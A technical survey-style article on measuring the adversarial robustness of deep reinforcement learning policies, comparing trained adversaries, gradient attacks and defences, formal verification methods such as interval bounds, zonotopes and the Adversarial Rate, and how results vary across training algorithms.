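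The adversary, trained with A2C, drove the car in front. Its reward was 1 divided by the time gap between the cars, capped at 100, so the reward rose as the follower got closer. The researchers limited the adversary's speed and acceleration to keep its driving plausible. Without such limits, an adversary might cause crashes that no follower could avoid.

Each follower faced the adversary in 50,000 five-minute episodes across four speed ranges. The adversary caused 11,227 collisions with the imitation policy and 16 with the reinforcement learning policy. In the speed range used to train both followers, the imitation policy averaged 486.6 collisions per run of 2,500 episodes, and the reinforcement learning policy averaged 0.

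The imitation policy had looked safer in earlier tests. In ten hours of simulated driving with manually designed manoeuvres, neither car had a collision, and the smallest gap was 1.74 seconds for the imitation policy and 1.11 seconds for the reinforcement learning policy. But testing with the adversary showed that the imitation policy kept accelerating to close a large gap even when the car ahead was braking.

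The collision totals include the adversary's early training, so they reflect both how vulnerable each policy was and how quickly the adversary found the policy's weaknesses. The adversary also learned different ways to cause a crash in different training runs, so a single run could miss some of them. In one speed range, the first collision with the reinforcement learning policy came after an average of 2,451 episodes, just before training ended at 2,500. If Kuutti and colleagues had stopped at 2,000 episodes, they would have found no collisions in that range.

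### A lower bound on the damage

Such near misses illustrate the main weakness of trained adversaries. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's nominal performance, $J(\pi,\nu)$ its average return under an adversary $\nu$, and $\hat{\nu}$ the adversary that the tester managed to train. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi,\hat{\nu}) \;\leq\; \max_{\nu}\,[\,J(\pi) - J(\pi,\nu)\,]$$

The left side is the regret that the tester measures, and the right side is the greatest regret possible within the budget. The two are equal only if training found the best possible adversary. If training stops too early or uses a poor learning rate, the measured regret will be too small and the policy will look more robust than it is. A failed attack may therefore only show that the adversary learned badly, although a successful one is good evidence of a weakness. Formal verification instead proves an upper limit on the damage.

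Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge that their adversary may not reach the best solution. They describe the result as a loose lower bound on resilience, but an imperfect search gives an upper bound, because if an adversary causes the greatest regret with eight perturbations, the smallest number needed is eight or fewer.

Even an extensive search for an adversary can miss stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 versions of their adversary against each policy and kept the most damaging, but in 5 of their 28 comparisons an older attack, Robust Sarsa, did more damage. Robust Sarsa learns a value for each action and uses it to choose false observations that lead to bad actions.

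The choice of attack can also change which policy looks better. On Hopper, a policy trained against an adversary had a return of 2,329 under Robust Sarsa, about twice the 1,130 of a policy trained to keep its actions steady when observations change. Under a stronger attack, Zhang and colleagues' adversary, the first policy's return was 976 and the second's was 1,076.

### Testing with thousands of adversaries

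In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (September 2026), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou re-examined how researchers use learned adversaries as a benchmark. They attacked policies from six robust training methods with the same 432 versions of PA-AD, which differed in learning rates and other settings, and compared the settings of the strongest 5 per cent of adversaries against each policy. The overlap was low, so settings that produced a strong adversary against one policy often produced a weak one against another. If a tester tunes an adversary against one policy and reuses the settings on others, those other policies will tend to look more robust than they are.

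The main test therefore used 2,328 adversaries per policy, compared with about 30 to 200 in most earlier work. These were 1,296 versions of PA-AD, 600 of Zhang and colleagues' SA-RL and 432 of Robust Sarsa. On Walker2d, a policy trained with PA-ATLA had a return of 4,701 against the strongest SA-RL adversary, or 81 per cent of its nominal performance. Robust Sarsa reduced the return to 1,624. In this case, using several kinds of attack mattered more than using hundreds of versions of one kind.

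Andam and colleagues found that the mean and median return across adversaries can rank policies badly. In a comparison of five policies, both measures favoured one that did well against most adversaries but failed catastrophically against a few. They recommend reporting the lowest return and the average return against the most damaging few per cent of adversaries.

However, their own figure for each adversary is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes, so an adversary that made a robot fall in one in five episodes might barely change it. A tester concerned about rare accidents should look at the worst episodes as well as the worst adversaries.

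The paper also introduces a training method, Advis, that estimates returns under attack without running an attack. Advis first calculates how far a perturbation within the budget could shift the policy's outputs. It uses these limits to approximate a worst-case policy $\pi^{wc}$, which makes good actions as unlikely as possible and bad actions as likely as possible. It then reweights $N$ episodes already collected by the current policy $\pi$:

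$$\hat{J}(\pi^{wc}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\prod_t \frac{\pi^{wc}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and the product runs over its steps. If two actions in an episode would each be half as likely under attack, the episode gets a quarter of its usual weight. This technique is called importance sampling. The weights can become extremely large or small in long episodes, so Advis uses shorter windows and more stable versions of the formula.

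The first six rows of the table show each method's lowest return against any of the three kinds of attack. The last two rows come from a companion paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used the same attacks. SA-Reg penalises a policy for changing its action probabilities when its observation changes slightly.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
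|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Radial | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 343 | 869 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,934 | 615 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,111 | 1,569 | 2,155 |
| Radial with SA-Reg | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |

Advis had the highest worst-case return among the first six methods on all three robots, though its lead over Radial on HalfCheetah was only 2 per cent. WocaR-RL's results changed the most from earlier tests. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) had reported a worst-case return for WocaR-RL on Walker 20 per cent above PA-ATLA's. In the new test, WocaR-RL scored 185 on Walker2d and PA-ATLA scored 1,624, even though WocaR-RL had the highest return there without an adversary, at 6,403.

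More thorough testing may explain this reversal, but so may changes to the training methods. Andam and colleagues reimplemented the methods and removed the SA-Reg penalty from all of them except SA-Reg itself. Liang and colleagues' original WocaR-RL included a weighted form of that penalty. When the companion paper restored SA-Reg, WocaR-RL's score on Walker2d rose from 185 to 4,444, about twice the score of Advis. Both methods combined with SA-Reg also beat Advis on HalfCheetah. On two of the three robots, Advis is therefore the most robust only if the other methods omit the penalty.

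SA-ATLA may also have scored low because it was trained for fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues trained their version for five million steps on these robots, while the 2026 comparison gave every method two million. Their version had worst-case returns of 2,170 on HalfCheetah and 2,213 on Walker2d, compared with 343 and 222 in the new test. Researchers would need to attack the original trained policies again to isolate the effect of using more adversaries.

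How each study chose which policies to report also affects the results. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies with each method and reported the one with median robustness. Andam and colleagues reported the policy that did best against the full set of attacks, which favours methods that occasionally produce an unusually robust policy.

As in CartPole, the size of the budget affects how well the test separates policies. Andam and colleagues attacked policies on Hopper with Robust Sarsa and varied the limit on how much the attack could change each sensor reading. Advis led SA-Reg by 640 points at a limit of 0.05, by 250 at 0.075 and by 37 at 0.1. Testing at a single large budget can therefore hide differences that matter under weaker attacks.

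Advis also had the highest worst-case returns when A3C replaced PPO as the training algorithm. That test used only Robust Sarsa, and on Hopper Advis led SA-Reg by 996 to 992.

Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. The full set of attacks took about 1,382 CPU-hours for each method on each robot, while training a policy took one to five hours. Trying a random selection of settings may take less computation. Up to 56 randomly chosen settings for Robust Sarsa produced no attack stronger than the best from the systematic search, but the results got closer to it as more settings were tried.

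### Cheaper attacks and their limits

RoAd-RL, the library that Behzadan and Hsu's benchmark predates by seven years, avoids this cost with attacks that need no training. Mohan and colleagues released it in June 2026 with three attacks that use the policy's gradients to change the current observation:

- FGSM moves every reading by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the policy's loss, so that $\tilde{o} = o + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_o \mathcal{L})$.
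- PGD takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one.
- JSMA changes only the most influential readings, two at a time by default.

All three are myopic in Sun and colleagues' sense, because they target the current decision without planning ahead. They are useful for finding obvious weaknesses, but surviving them is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a well-trained adversary.

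RoAd-RL also has seven defences, which alter the observation before it reaches the policy. They limit readings to a fixed range, average recent readings, take their median, add random noise, round the values, clip outliers, or replace suspicious observations with the last clean one. The main metric is the area under the curve of return against budget, for budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the area for the same policy with no attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss. Other metrics include the drop in return and the rate of early termination.

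The benchmark tested DQN, PPO and SAC policies on LunarLander, a spacecraft landing game, and on a simulated motorway. It covered 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence, with 600 episodes for each. The table shows some of the scores.

| Policy and attack | No defence | Averaging | Suspicious-input detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | −2.019 |
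| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
| Motorway SAC, PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.170 |
| Motorway PPO, PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Some defences did more harm than the attacks. The detector made the LunarLander policies' returns negative, and it cut the motorway SAC policy's score to 0.170, even though the attack alone had done no damage. Averaging nearly halved the same policy's score, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong. Evaluators should therefore also test a defence with no attack, to measure how much it lowers performance.

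High scores need checking too. The LunarLander PPO policy scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack with no defence, which would mean that the attacks improved its performance. Mohan and colleagues attribute this to a weak policy that sometimes benefited from the disturbance, and they warn against treating it as robustness. The motorway PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence. A policy that ignored its observations would score the same, so a tester should check whether the policy's actions change when the traffic does.

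The DQN results also show that a nominally stronger attack can do less damage. PGD refines its perturbation over several steps, but it reduced the LunarLander DQN's score less than FGSM did. Both attacks are designed to increase the policy's loss at the current step, but a larger loss does not always lead to a lower return.

RoAd-RL may also overstate how well the defences work, because it calculates each attack from the policy alone and applies the defence afterwards. An adversary trained against the policy and its defence together could learn to get around both. For example, it could repeat the same error for several steps so that averaging would not remove it. The improvement from 0.590 to 0.752 for the LunarLander SAC policy might be smaller against such an adversary.

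## Formal verification of how a policy responds to perturbed inputs

Formal verification covers every perturbation within the budget at once, whereas testing against trained adversaries, however many, can miss a stronger one. A verifier calculates a set guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce under these perturbations. If all the outputs in that set lead to the same action, no perturbation within the budget can change the action.

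*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines the basic problem by a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The allowed inputs often form a box, in which each sensor reading may be wrong by up to a fixed amount. The forbidden outputs may be those that change the action, or only those that break a safety rule, such as driving forward when there is an obstacle ahead. The verifier may prove that no allowed input leads to a forbidden output, find a counterexample, or fail to reach an answer.

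### Interval arithmetic on one neuron

Suppose a simplified DQN for CartPole has a single hidden neuron,

$$h = \max(0,\; 2a - b)$$

where $a$ is the pole's lean to the right in degrees and $b$ is the speed at which it is swinging back to the left, in degrees per second. The readings are 3 and 1.5, with possible errors of up to 1 and 0.5, so $a$ is between 2 and 4 and $b$ is between 1 and 2. The smallest possible $h$ is $2 \times 2 - 2 = 2$, and the largest is $2 \times 4 - 1 = 7$.

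Suppose the value of pushing right is $10 + 2h$ and the value of pushing left is $8 + h$, where $h$ is between 2 and 7. The first value is then between 14 and 24, and the second is between 10 and 15. These ranges overlap, so interval arithmetic cannot prove that the policy will always push right. It always will, however, because the difference between the two values is $2 + h$, which is at least 4. The ranges overlap only because the lowest value of pushing right occurs at $h = 2$ and the highest value of pushing left occurs at $h = 7$, and $h$ cannot be both at once.

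Splitting the box at $a = 3$ solves the problem. If $a$ is between 2 and 3, $h$ is at most 5, so pushing right is worth at least 14 and pushing left at most 13. If $a$ is between 3 and 4, $h$ is at least 4, so pushing right is worth at least 18 and pushing left at most 15. Pushing right is worth more in both halves, so the action cannot change. But the number of boxes to check grows quickly. Halving the range of each of CartPole's four readings once gives 16 boxes, and doing so ten times gives about a trillion.

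Verifiers can also use tighter bounds that track how each output depends on the inputs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) describes interval bounds as quick to compute but very loose, and uses a considerably tighter method that takes a few times as long as running the network normally. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 neural network verification competition, combines bounds of this kind with splitting.

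A trained DQN can also use such bounds to choose its actions, as in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In the example, the right push has the better guarantee, at least 14 compared with at least 10 for the left push.

### Measuring the unsafe share of the input space

A single counterexample does not show whether a policy fails in one tiny corner of the input space or in half of it. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure the Adversarial Rate, the share of a chosen input domain $D$ in which the policy breaks a safety rule:

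$$\text{Adversarial Rate} = \frac{\text{volume of inputs in } D \text{ that lead to an unsafe action}}{\text{volume of } D}$$

A changed decision counts only if it breaks the rule. If a perturbation makes a robot pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right, and both routes are safe, the rate stays the same. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses a stricter metric, the Action Certification Rate, which is the share of actions in test episodes that no perturbation within the budget can change.

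Corsi and colleagues' tool, ProVe, computes the Adversarial Rate as follows:

1. Calculate bounds on the network's outputs for the whole domain.
2. Mark the box as safe if every output within the bounds obeys the rule, or unsafe if every output breaks it.
3. If neither is certain, split the box and repeat the process for each part.
4. Stop when every box has an answer or the undecided boxes reach a minimum size.
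5. Add up the volumes of the unsafe boxes and divide by the volume of the domain.

Measuring the whole unsafe region is harder than finding one counterexample. Corsi and colleagues therefore started with an approximate method, which splits the domain repeatedly, measures one of the pieces and scales up the result. This method is unreliable when less than about 1 per cent of the domain is unsafe, so they checked those cases with a formal verifier.

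Marzari and colleagues report that, on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the unsafe region, while an approximate one found 90.5 per cent of it in 0.3 seconds. On CartPole, three approximate methods found only about 76 per cent of the region, so a rate based on those results could make the policy look safer than it is.

### What the Adversarial Rate showed

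Corsi and colleagues tested policies on two tasks. In Jumping World, a policy crosses a grid and must not move towards an obstacle that its sensors detect. In the navigation task, a wheeled robot uses distance readings to reach a target without a map. They trained policies with PPO and, for navigation, also with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that relies on learned action values. They then ran extra tests starting near the unsafe inputs that ProVe had found.

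| Task and algorithm | Collisions in ordinary tests | Adversarial Rate | Collisions near unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping World, PPO | 0% | 0.05–0.09% | 1.1–2.1% |
| Navigation, PPO | 1–2% | 0.8–2.8% | 17–23% |
| Navigation, TD3 | 1–2% | 1.0–6.5% | 12–34% |

The Jumping World policies each took about 120,000 actions in ordinary tests without a collision, yet all of them had unsafe inputs. If those actions had sampled the input domain uniformly, an Adversarial Rate of 0.05 per cent would have produced about 60 violations. The policies probably encounter unsafe inputs much less often than that. The Adversarial Rate weights likely and unlikely inputs equally, so it can reveal hidden weaknesses but is a poor estimate of how often accidents will happen.

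Corsi and colleagues found vulnerable policies with both training algorithms, PPO and TD3, and concluded that the vulnerability does not depend on the algorithm. The average rate in navigation was 1.8 per cent for five PPO policies and 3.5 per cent for four TD3 policies, but this is too little data to tell whether the algorithms differ. The two tasks are also hard to compare because they use different safety rules and input domains.

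Larger networks had higher rates. Going from two layers of 32 neurons to six layers of 256 raised the average from 0.09 to 0.20 per cent in Jumping World and from 1.69 to 4.59 per cent in navigation. Each average covers only four policies. ProVe also tends to overestimate the unsafe region, and looser bounds in larger networks could account for some of the increase. The activation function had no consistent effect. Networks using swish had the lowest rate in Jumping World and the highest in navigation.

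Policies that differed only in their random seed had different unsafe regions. Inputs that were dangerous for one navigation policy caused collisions in only 1 to 3 per cent of tests with the other four, about the same as in ordinary testing. The unsafe regions also moved during training, even between snapshots 20 episodes apart. An Adversarial Rate therefore applies only to the weights it was calculated for, and testers need to recalculate it after any further training.

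### From one decision to a whole episode

A proof about one decision does not directly guarantee a policy's return. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as errors build up. For example, a car whose steering is never wrong by more than one degree can still drift off the road.

The simplest case is a DQN whose action cannot be changed at any step by a perturbation within the budget. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* found this for a policy in the Atari game Pong, so no such perturbation could change the policy's return, though this holds only for the starting conditions tested. If perturbations allow $m$ possible actions at each of $n$ steps, a tester may have to check $m^n$ action sequences (the paper prints $n^m$). With two possible actions at each of twenty steps, there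 are more than a million sequences.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, calculate a certified radius $r_t$ for each step, which is a perturbation size that cannot change the action. In an environment without randomness, the return is certain to stay the same if the budget $\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\varepsilon < \min_t r_t$$

A single decision that a small perturbation can change may limit CROP's guarantee for an entire episode. For larger perturbation budgets, CROP follows every action that a perturbation could cause and reports the lowest return it finds. Some policies performed equally well under attack but had very different guarantees. The guarantees apply to a modified policy that averages its action values over many noisy copies of each observation. CROP estimates these averages from samples, so its guarantees hold only with high probability.

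If the policy outputs action probabilities, a general formula can turn a limit on how much they change into a limit on lost return. With $V$ as the discounted return from a state, $\tilde{V}$ as the same return under the worst attack and $R_{max}$ as the largest reward in absolute size, the 2020 paper proves that

$$\max_s\,[V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)] \;\leq\; 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{max}\, D$$

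Here $D$ is the largest total shift in action probabilities that a perturbation can cause in any state. For CartPole with $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula multiplies $D$ by 19,802. The discounted return cannot exceed 100, so the formula is informative only if perturbations shift the probabilities by less than about half a percentage point in every state.

A more precise method, reachability analysis, includes the environment's physics. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the verifier starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the calculation from that set. Each set may include states that the system cannot reach, and these carry over into later steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls the result "excess conservatism" and describes an alternative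 that analyses several steps together.

Whole-episode guarantees also differ in how they limit perturbations. CROP limits the perturbation at each step, while *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) limits the total over the episode. Under the usual Euclidean measure, a perturbation of 0.1 at each of 100 steps has a total size of 1, so a per-step budget of 0.1 allows ten times the total perturbation of an episode budget of 0.1. Li and colleagues found that training policies to avoid risk generally raised their guaranteed performance, but too much caution lowered it.

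### Training policies on whole sets of inputs

Policies can also be trained to make verification easier. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, pass the whole set of possible observations through the network during training. They represent the set as a zonotope,

$$Z = \{c + G\beta : -1 \leq \beta_i \leq 1 \text{ for every } i\}$$

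where $c$ is the centre and the columns of $G$ are the directions in which the set extends.

In the one-neuron example, the readings become $a = 3 + \beta_1$ and $b = 1.5 + 0.5\beta_2$. Pushing right is worth $19 + 4\beta_1 - \beta_2$, and pushing left is worth $12.5 + 2\beta_1 - 0.5\beta_2$. Both formulas contain the same $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so the verifier can subtract one from the other to get a difference of at least 4. This proves, without splitting the box, that the action cannot change. If a neuron could be either active or inactive within the set, the zonotope needs an extra term to cover the approximation error.

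The training method builds on DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions:

1. Build a zonotope that contains every observation within the budget.
2. Pass it through the actor to get a set that contains every possible action.
3. Carry out the action at the centre of that set and store the result.
4. Update the critic, using either single actions or whole sets.
5. Update the actor to increase the value of the central action and make the action set smaller.

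Wendl and colleagues compared set-based training with standard training and several attack-based methods on small control tasks, such as flying a quadrotor and balancing a pendulum. They used reachability analysis to calculate a guaranteed minimum return. In the best case, policies from set-based training remained verifiable under perturbations nine times larger than policies from standard training did.

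Policies trained against particular attacks did better under those attacks, but their guaranteed returns were no better than those from standard training. Set-based training shrinks the sets that verifiers work with, so some of its advantage in guaranteed returns may come from tighter bounds instead of better behaviour. The guarantees therefore don't prove that the attack-trained policies were less robust than the set-trained ones.

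The extra robustness meant that the most cautious quadrotor policy took longer to reach its target. Training also took about twice as long as with the standard method when only the actor used sets, and about five times as long when the critic used them too.

### Errors in opposite directions

Attacks and proofs give limits on opposite sides of a policy's true worst-case return:

$$\text{guaranteed return} \;\leq\; \text{worst-case return} \;\leq\; \text{return under the strongest attack found}$$

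If a proof guarantees a return of 300 and the strongest attack lowers the return to 400, the true worst-case return is between 300 and 400. The gap may exist because the attack is too weak and overestimates the policy's robustness, or because the proof is too loose and underestimates it. A better attack or a tighter proof would narrow the range. In some of Wu and colleagues' tests, the two figures matched, so the worst-case return was known exactly for those perturbation budgets.

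A failed proof can be the fault of the verifier. Wendl and colleagues ran four verification tools on the same navigation policies:

| Training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 423 s | 130 s | No proof | No proof |
| Set-based | 2 s | 21 s | 4 s | 1,903 s |

Two tools verified the standard policy, so the other two failed because of their own limitations. A tester who used only JuliaReach or NNV might have wrongly concluded that the policy was unsafe.

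Scale is another obstacle. The policies in these tests had hidden layers of only 64 and 32 neurons. According to Wendl and colleagues, existing tools cannot yet verify whole episodes for the more complex simulated robots common in reinforcement learning, such as Hopper. Verifying a single output is possible for much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes tests on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these tests changed only one pixel. For another test, the organisers had to shrink the vision transformers to two or three layers.

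Proofs also depend on the verification software and its assumptions. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, because a false guarantee could be dangerous. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change whether an input close to the limit counts as a counterexample.

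A correct proof covers only the inputs, rules and environment that the tester specified. A CartPole proof for angle errors of up to one degree would not cover an error of two degrees or a delayed push. A proof about a whole episode also relies on a model of the physics, so it may not hold if the real track has more friction than the model.

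## Whether the measures hold across training algorithms

A DQN policy and a PPO policy can get the same robustness score without being equally robust. The training algorithm may change both how well a policy withstands perturbations and how the test works, and the score combines these two effects.

Some differences between algorithms are real. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) compared algorithms on Atari games with and without "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the score on Asterix of the Brute, a method that assumes the game always responds the same way, fell from 6,909 points to 308, while DQN's fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Differences in smoothness may also make some algorithms more robust than others. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019) reports that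 policies whose behaviour changes gradually with the state are harder to attack, so an algorithm that produces smoother policies should produce more robust ones.

Other differences come from the test itself.

### How the algorithm affects the test

Some attacks require the value of each action. DQN outputs these values, but for A2C and PPO2 Behzadan and Hsu had to reconstruct them from the reward and the critic's value for the next state. Every CartPole step earns the same reward, so the ranking of the two actions, pushing left and pushing right, depends on the critic's values for two nearly identical next states. If the true values are 97.0 and 97.3, a critic with errors of half a point can easily rank them in the wrong order.

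Such an error can weaken the attack. The adversary forces the action with the lowest value. With DQN, that is always the opposite of the push the policy chose, because the policy takes the action with the highest value. With A2C or PPO2, the critic may give its lowest value to the push the actor has already chosen, so the adversary uses up a perturbation without changing anything. This may partly explain why A2C and PPO2 have much smaller regrets than DQN with a budget of five perturbations. Training length may also contribute, since the DQN policy trained for 100,000 steps, A2C for 500,000 and PPO2 for a million.

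A tester with a simulator can avoid the problem by estimating action values the same way for every policy. For each action, the tester restores a saved state, forces that action, lets the policy finish the episode, and averages the returns over several repeats.

Attacks that use gradients have a similar difficulty. They usually try to make the policy's preferred action less probable, but a DQN has no action probabilities. The usual solution is to apply softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the network's output for action $a$, $p_a$ is its softmax probability and $a^*$ is the preferred action, the attack follows the gradient

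$$\sum_{a \neq a^*} p_a\,(\nabla z_a - \nabla z_{a^*})$$

For a DQN, the outputs $z_a$ are action values, so the gradient depends on the reward scale. Two action values that differ by 1 become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes the same policy's values differ by 100, and the second probability falls to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The gradient may then round to zero, so the attack does nothing and the policy looks perfectly robust. With three or more actions, the reward scale also changes the direction of the attack by changing how much weight each alternative action gets.

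The same budget can allow an adversary to change the readings more for one algorithm than for another. In RoAd-RL, Mohan and colleagues limit the change to each reading for policies with discrete actions, such as DQN, but limit the Euclidean length of the whole change for policies with continuous actions, such as SAC. LunarLander has eight readings, so with a budget of 0.05, DQN's adversary can change all eight by 0.05, for a Euclidean length of about 0.14, while SAC's adversary is limited to a length of 0.05.

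The ranking of the two policies also depended on the attack. SAC scored higher than DQN under FGSM (0.967 against 0.793) but much lower under PGD. SAC's adversary had a smaller budget, which could explain SAC's higher score under FGSM but not its lower score under PGD. However, the two policies also played different versions of the game, and the benchmark used only one trained policy for each algorithm.

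### Sampled actions and most probable actions

For policies that output probabilities, the choice between sampling actions and always taking the most probable one can reverse a robustness ranking. Suppose a perturbation lowers policy A's probability of the correct push from 0.55 to 0.45, and policy B's from 0.95 to 0.55. If the policies always take the most probable action, A switches from always right to always wrong and B doesn't change. If they sample, A's error rate rises by 10 percentage points, from 45 to 55 per cent, while B's rises by 40, from 5 to 45 per cent.

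Published comparisons suggest that, without perturbations, it often matters little whether a policy samples its actions or chooses them deterministically. *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies* (2019) found that PPO performed no worse when tested without sampling. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) also reports similar results from both methods and gives two reasons. After enough training, one action often has nearly all the probability, and when two actions are about equally probable, they may lead to the same schedule. Neither reason guarantees similar results under attack, since an attack can push a policy out of the states where one action dominates.

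When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, testers often use the mean of the policy's distribution as the action. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* also calculates its attack on SAC through this mean. A result obtained this way may not hold when the same policy samples its actions.

### Different policies reach different states

A policy's loss depends on the mistakes it makes and on the states in which it makes them. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, express this with a standard formula:

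$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here the loss is the fall in expected discounted return, and $\pi$ is the unperturbed policy. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than $\pi$'s average action in state $s$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over episodes played under attack, which may reach states far from those the policy normally visits.

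A DQN policy might keep the cart near the centre of the track while a PPO policy lets it drift towards the edge. The same wrong push then has almost no effect on the DQN policy's return but may end the PPO policy's episode. That is a real difference in robustness, but a tester who measures only the return can't tell whether the PPO policy makes more mistakes or makes them in more dangerous places. The tester could separate the two explanations by running both policies on the same fixed list of states.

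### The first comparison of algorithms

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) made the first comparison of this kind. Huang, Papernot and colleagues trained policies for four Atari games with the same network design and three algorithms: DQN, A3C and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept up to three whose scores were within 80 per cent of the best. For some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, only one policy met this threshold.

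The attack applied FGSM to every frame, and returns were averaged over ten episodes. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and in many cases changing each pixel by only 0.001 cut the return by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image can't record a change that small, because its brightness levels are about 0.004 apart.

All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies, but DQN's were more vulnerable than the others, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders when the attack could change every pixel slightly. Huang and colleagues show this difference as curves for each game and do not give an overall number.

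The result is suggestive, but the comparison is too small to show that the algorithm caused it. Each combination had at most three policies, and the attack used a softmax to get action probabilities from DQN, while A3C and TRPO supplied their own. The A3C and TRPO policies each trained for 200 million steps. The DQN policies trained for two days, but their total number of steps is not given.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation calculated on one policy harms another. These perturbations did less damage when the two policies were trained with different algorithms than when they were trained with the same one, but they still lowered the return significantly in most games. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes similar results in strategy games. Attacks designed for DQN remained effective against A2C and PPO, while attacks designed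 for A2C had to be applied more often to harm policies trained with other algorithms.

An attack calculated on a different policy is a useful check on a policy's robustness score. It should normally do less damage than a direct attack, which uses the policy's own gradients. If it does more, the direct attack has probably failed, perhaps because of vanishing gradients, and the policy's score is too high.

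### Matching the budget to the policy

A fixed budget can be too harsh for one policy and trivial for another. Chen, Liu and Katz showed this first with individual sensor readings. They took a PPO policy for Hopper with a normal return of 3,548 and added a constant error of 0.4 to one reading at a time. The return was 3,584 when the error was in the torso's angle, but only 415 when it was in the torso's angular velocity.

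They then compared PPO with three robust versions on HalfCheetah. SA-PPO penalises changes in the policy's actions when observations change slightly, ATLA-PPO trains against an adversary, and WocaR-PPO trains on an estimate of the worst case. With the usual budget, which allows the same error $\varepsilon$ in every reading, PPO lost 399 of its 422 points of discounted return at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, while SA-PPO lost 12 of its 349.

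Their alternative starts from the loss. The tester chooses a tolerance $\beta$, in points of discounted return, and looks for the largest errors that keep the worst-case loss within it. Each reading gets its own limit $r_i(s)$, which changes with the state. An exact solution would require knowing which states the policy reaches under every possible attack, so the method uses the states of the unperturbed policy and adds a penalty for attacks that change the policy's behaviour a lot. It then approximates the constraint as

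$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_i \left(|g_i(s)|\, r_i(s) + \tfrac{1}{2} M_i(s)\, r_i(s)^2\right)\right] \leq (1-\gamma)\beta$$

where $g_i(s)$ estimates how quickly a small error in reading $i$ affects the advantage and $M_i(s)$ estimates how much faster the damage grows as the error increases. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 20$, the estimated damage may average 0.2 points per step. The solution is

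$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}$$

where $\kappa$ is a single number that rises with the tolerance. The limits are therefore small for readings to which the policy is sensitive. The tester estimates $\kappa$ from unperturbed episodes, then calculates the limits at every step of the test and lets an attacker choose errors within them.

The table shows the largest discounted loss that any of four attacks caused on HalfCheetah.

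| Policy | Nominal discounted return | Loss at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Loss at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 20$ | Loss at $\beta = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 421.5 | 84.8 | 399.2 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| SA-PPO | 349.4 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
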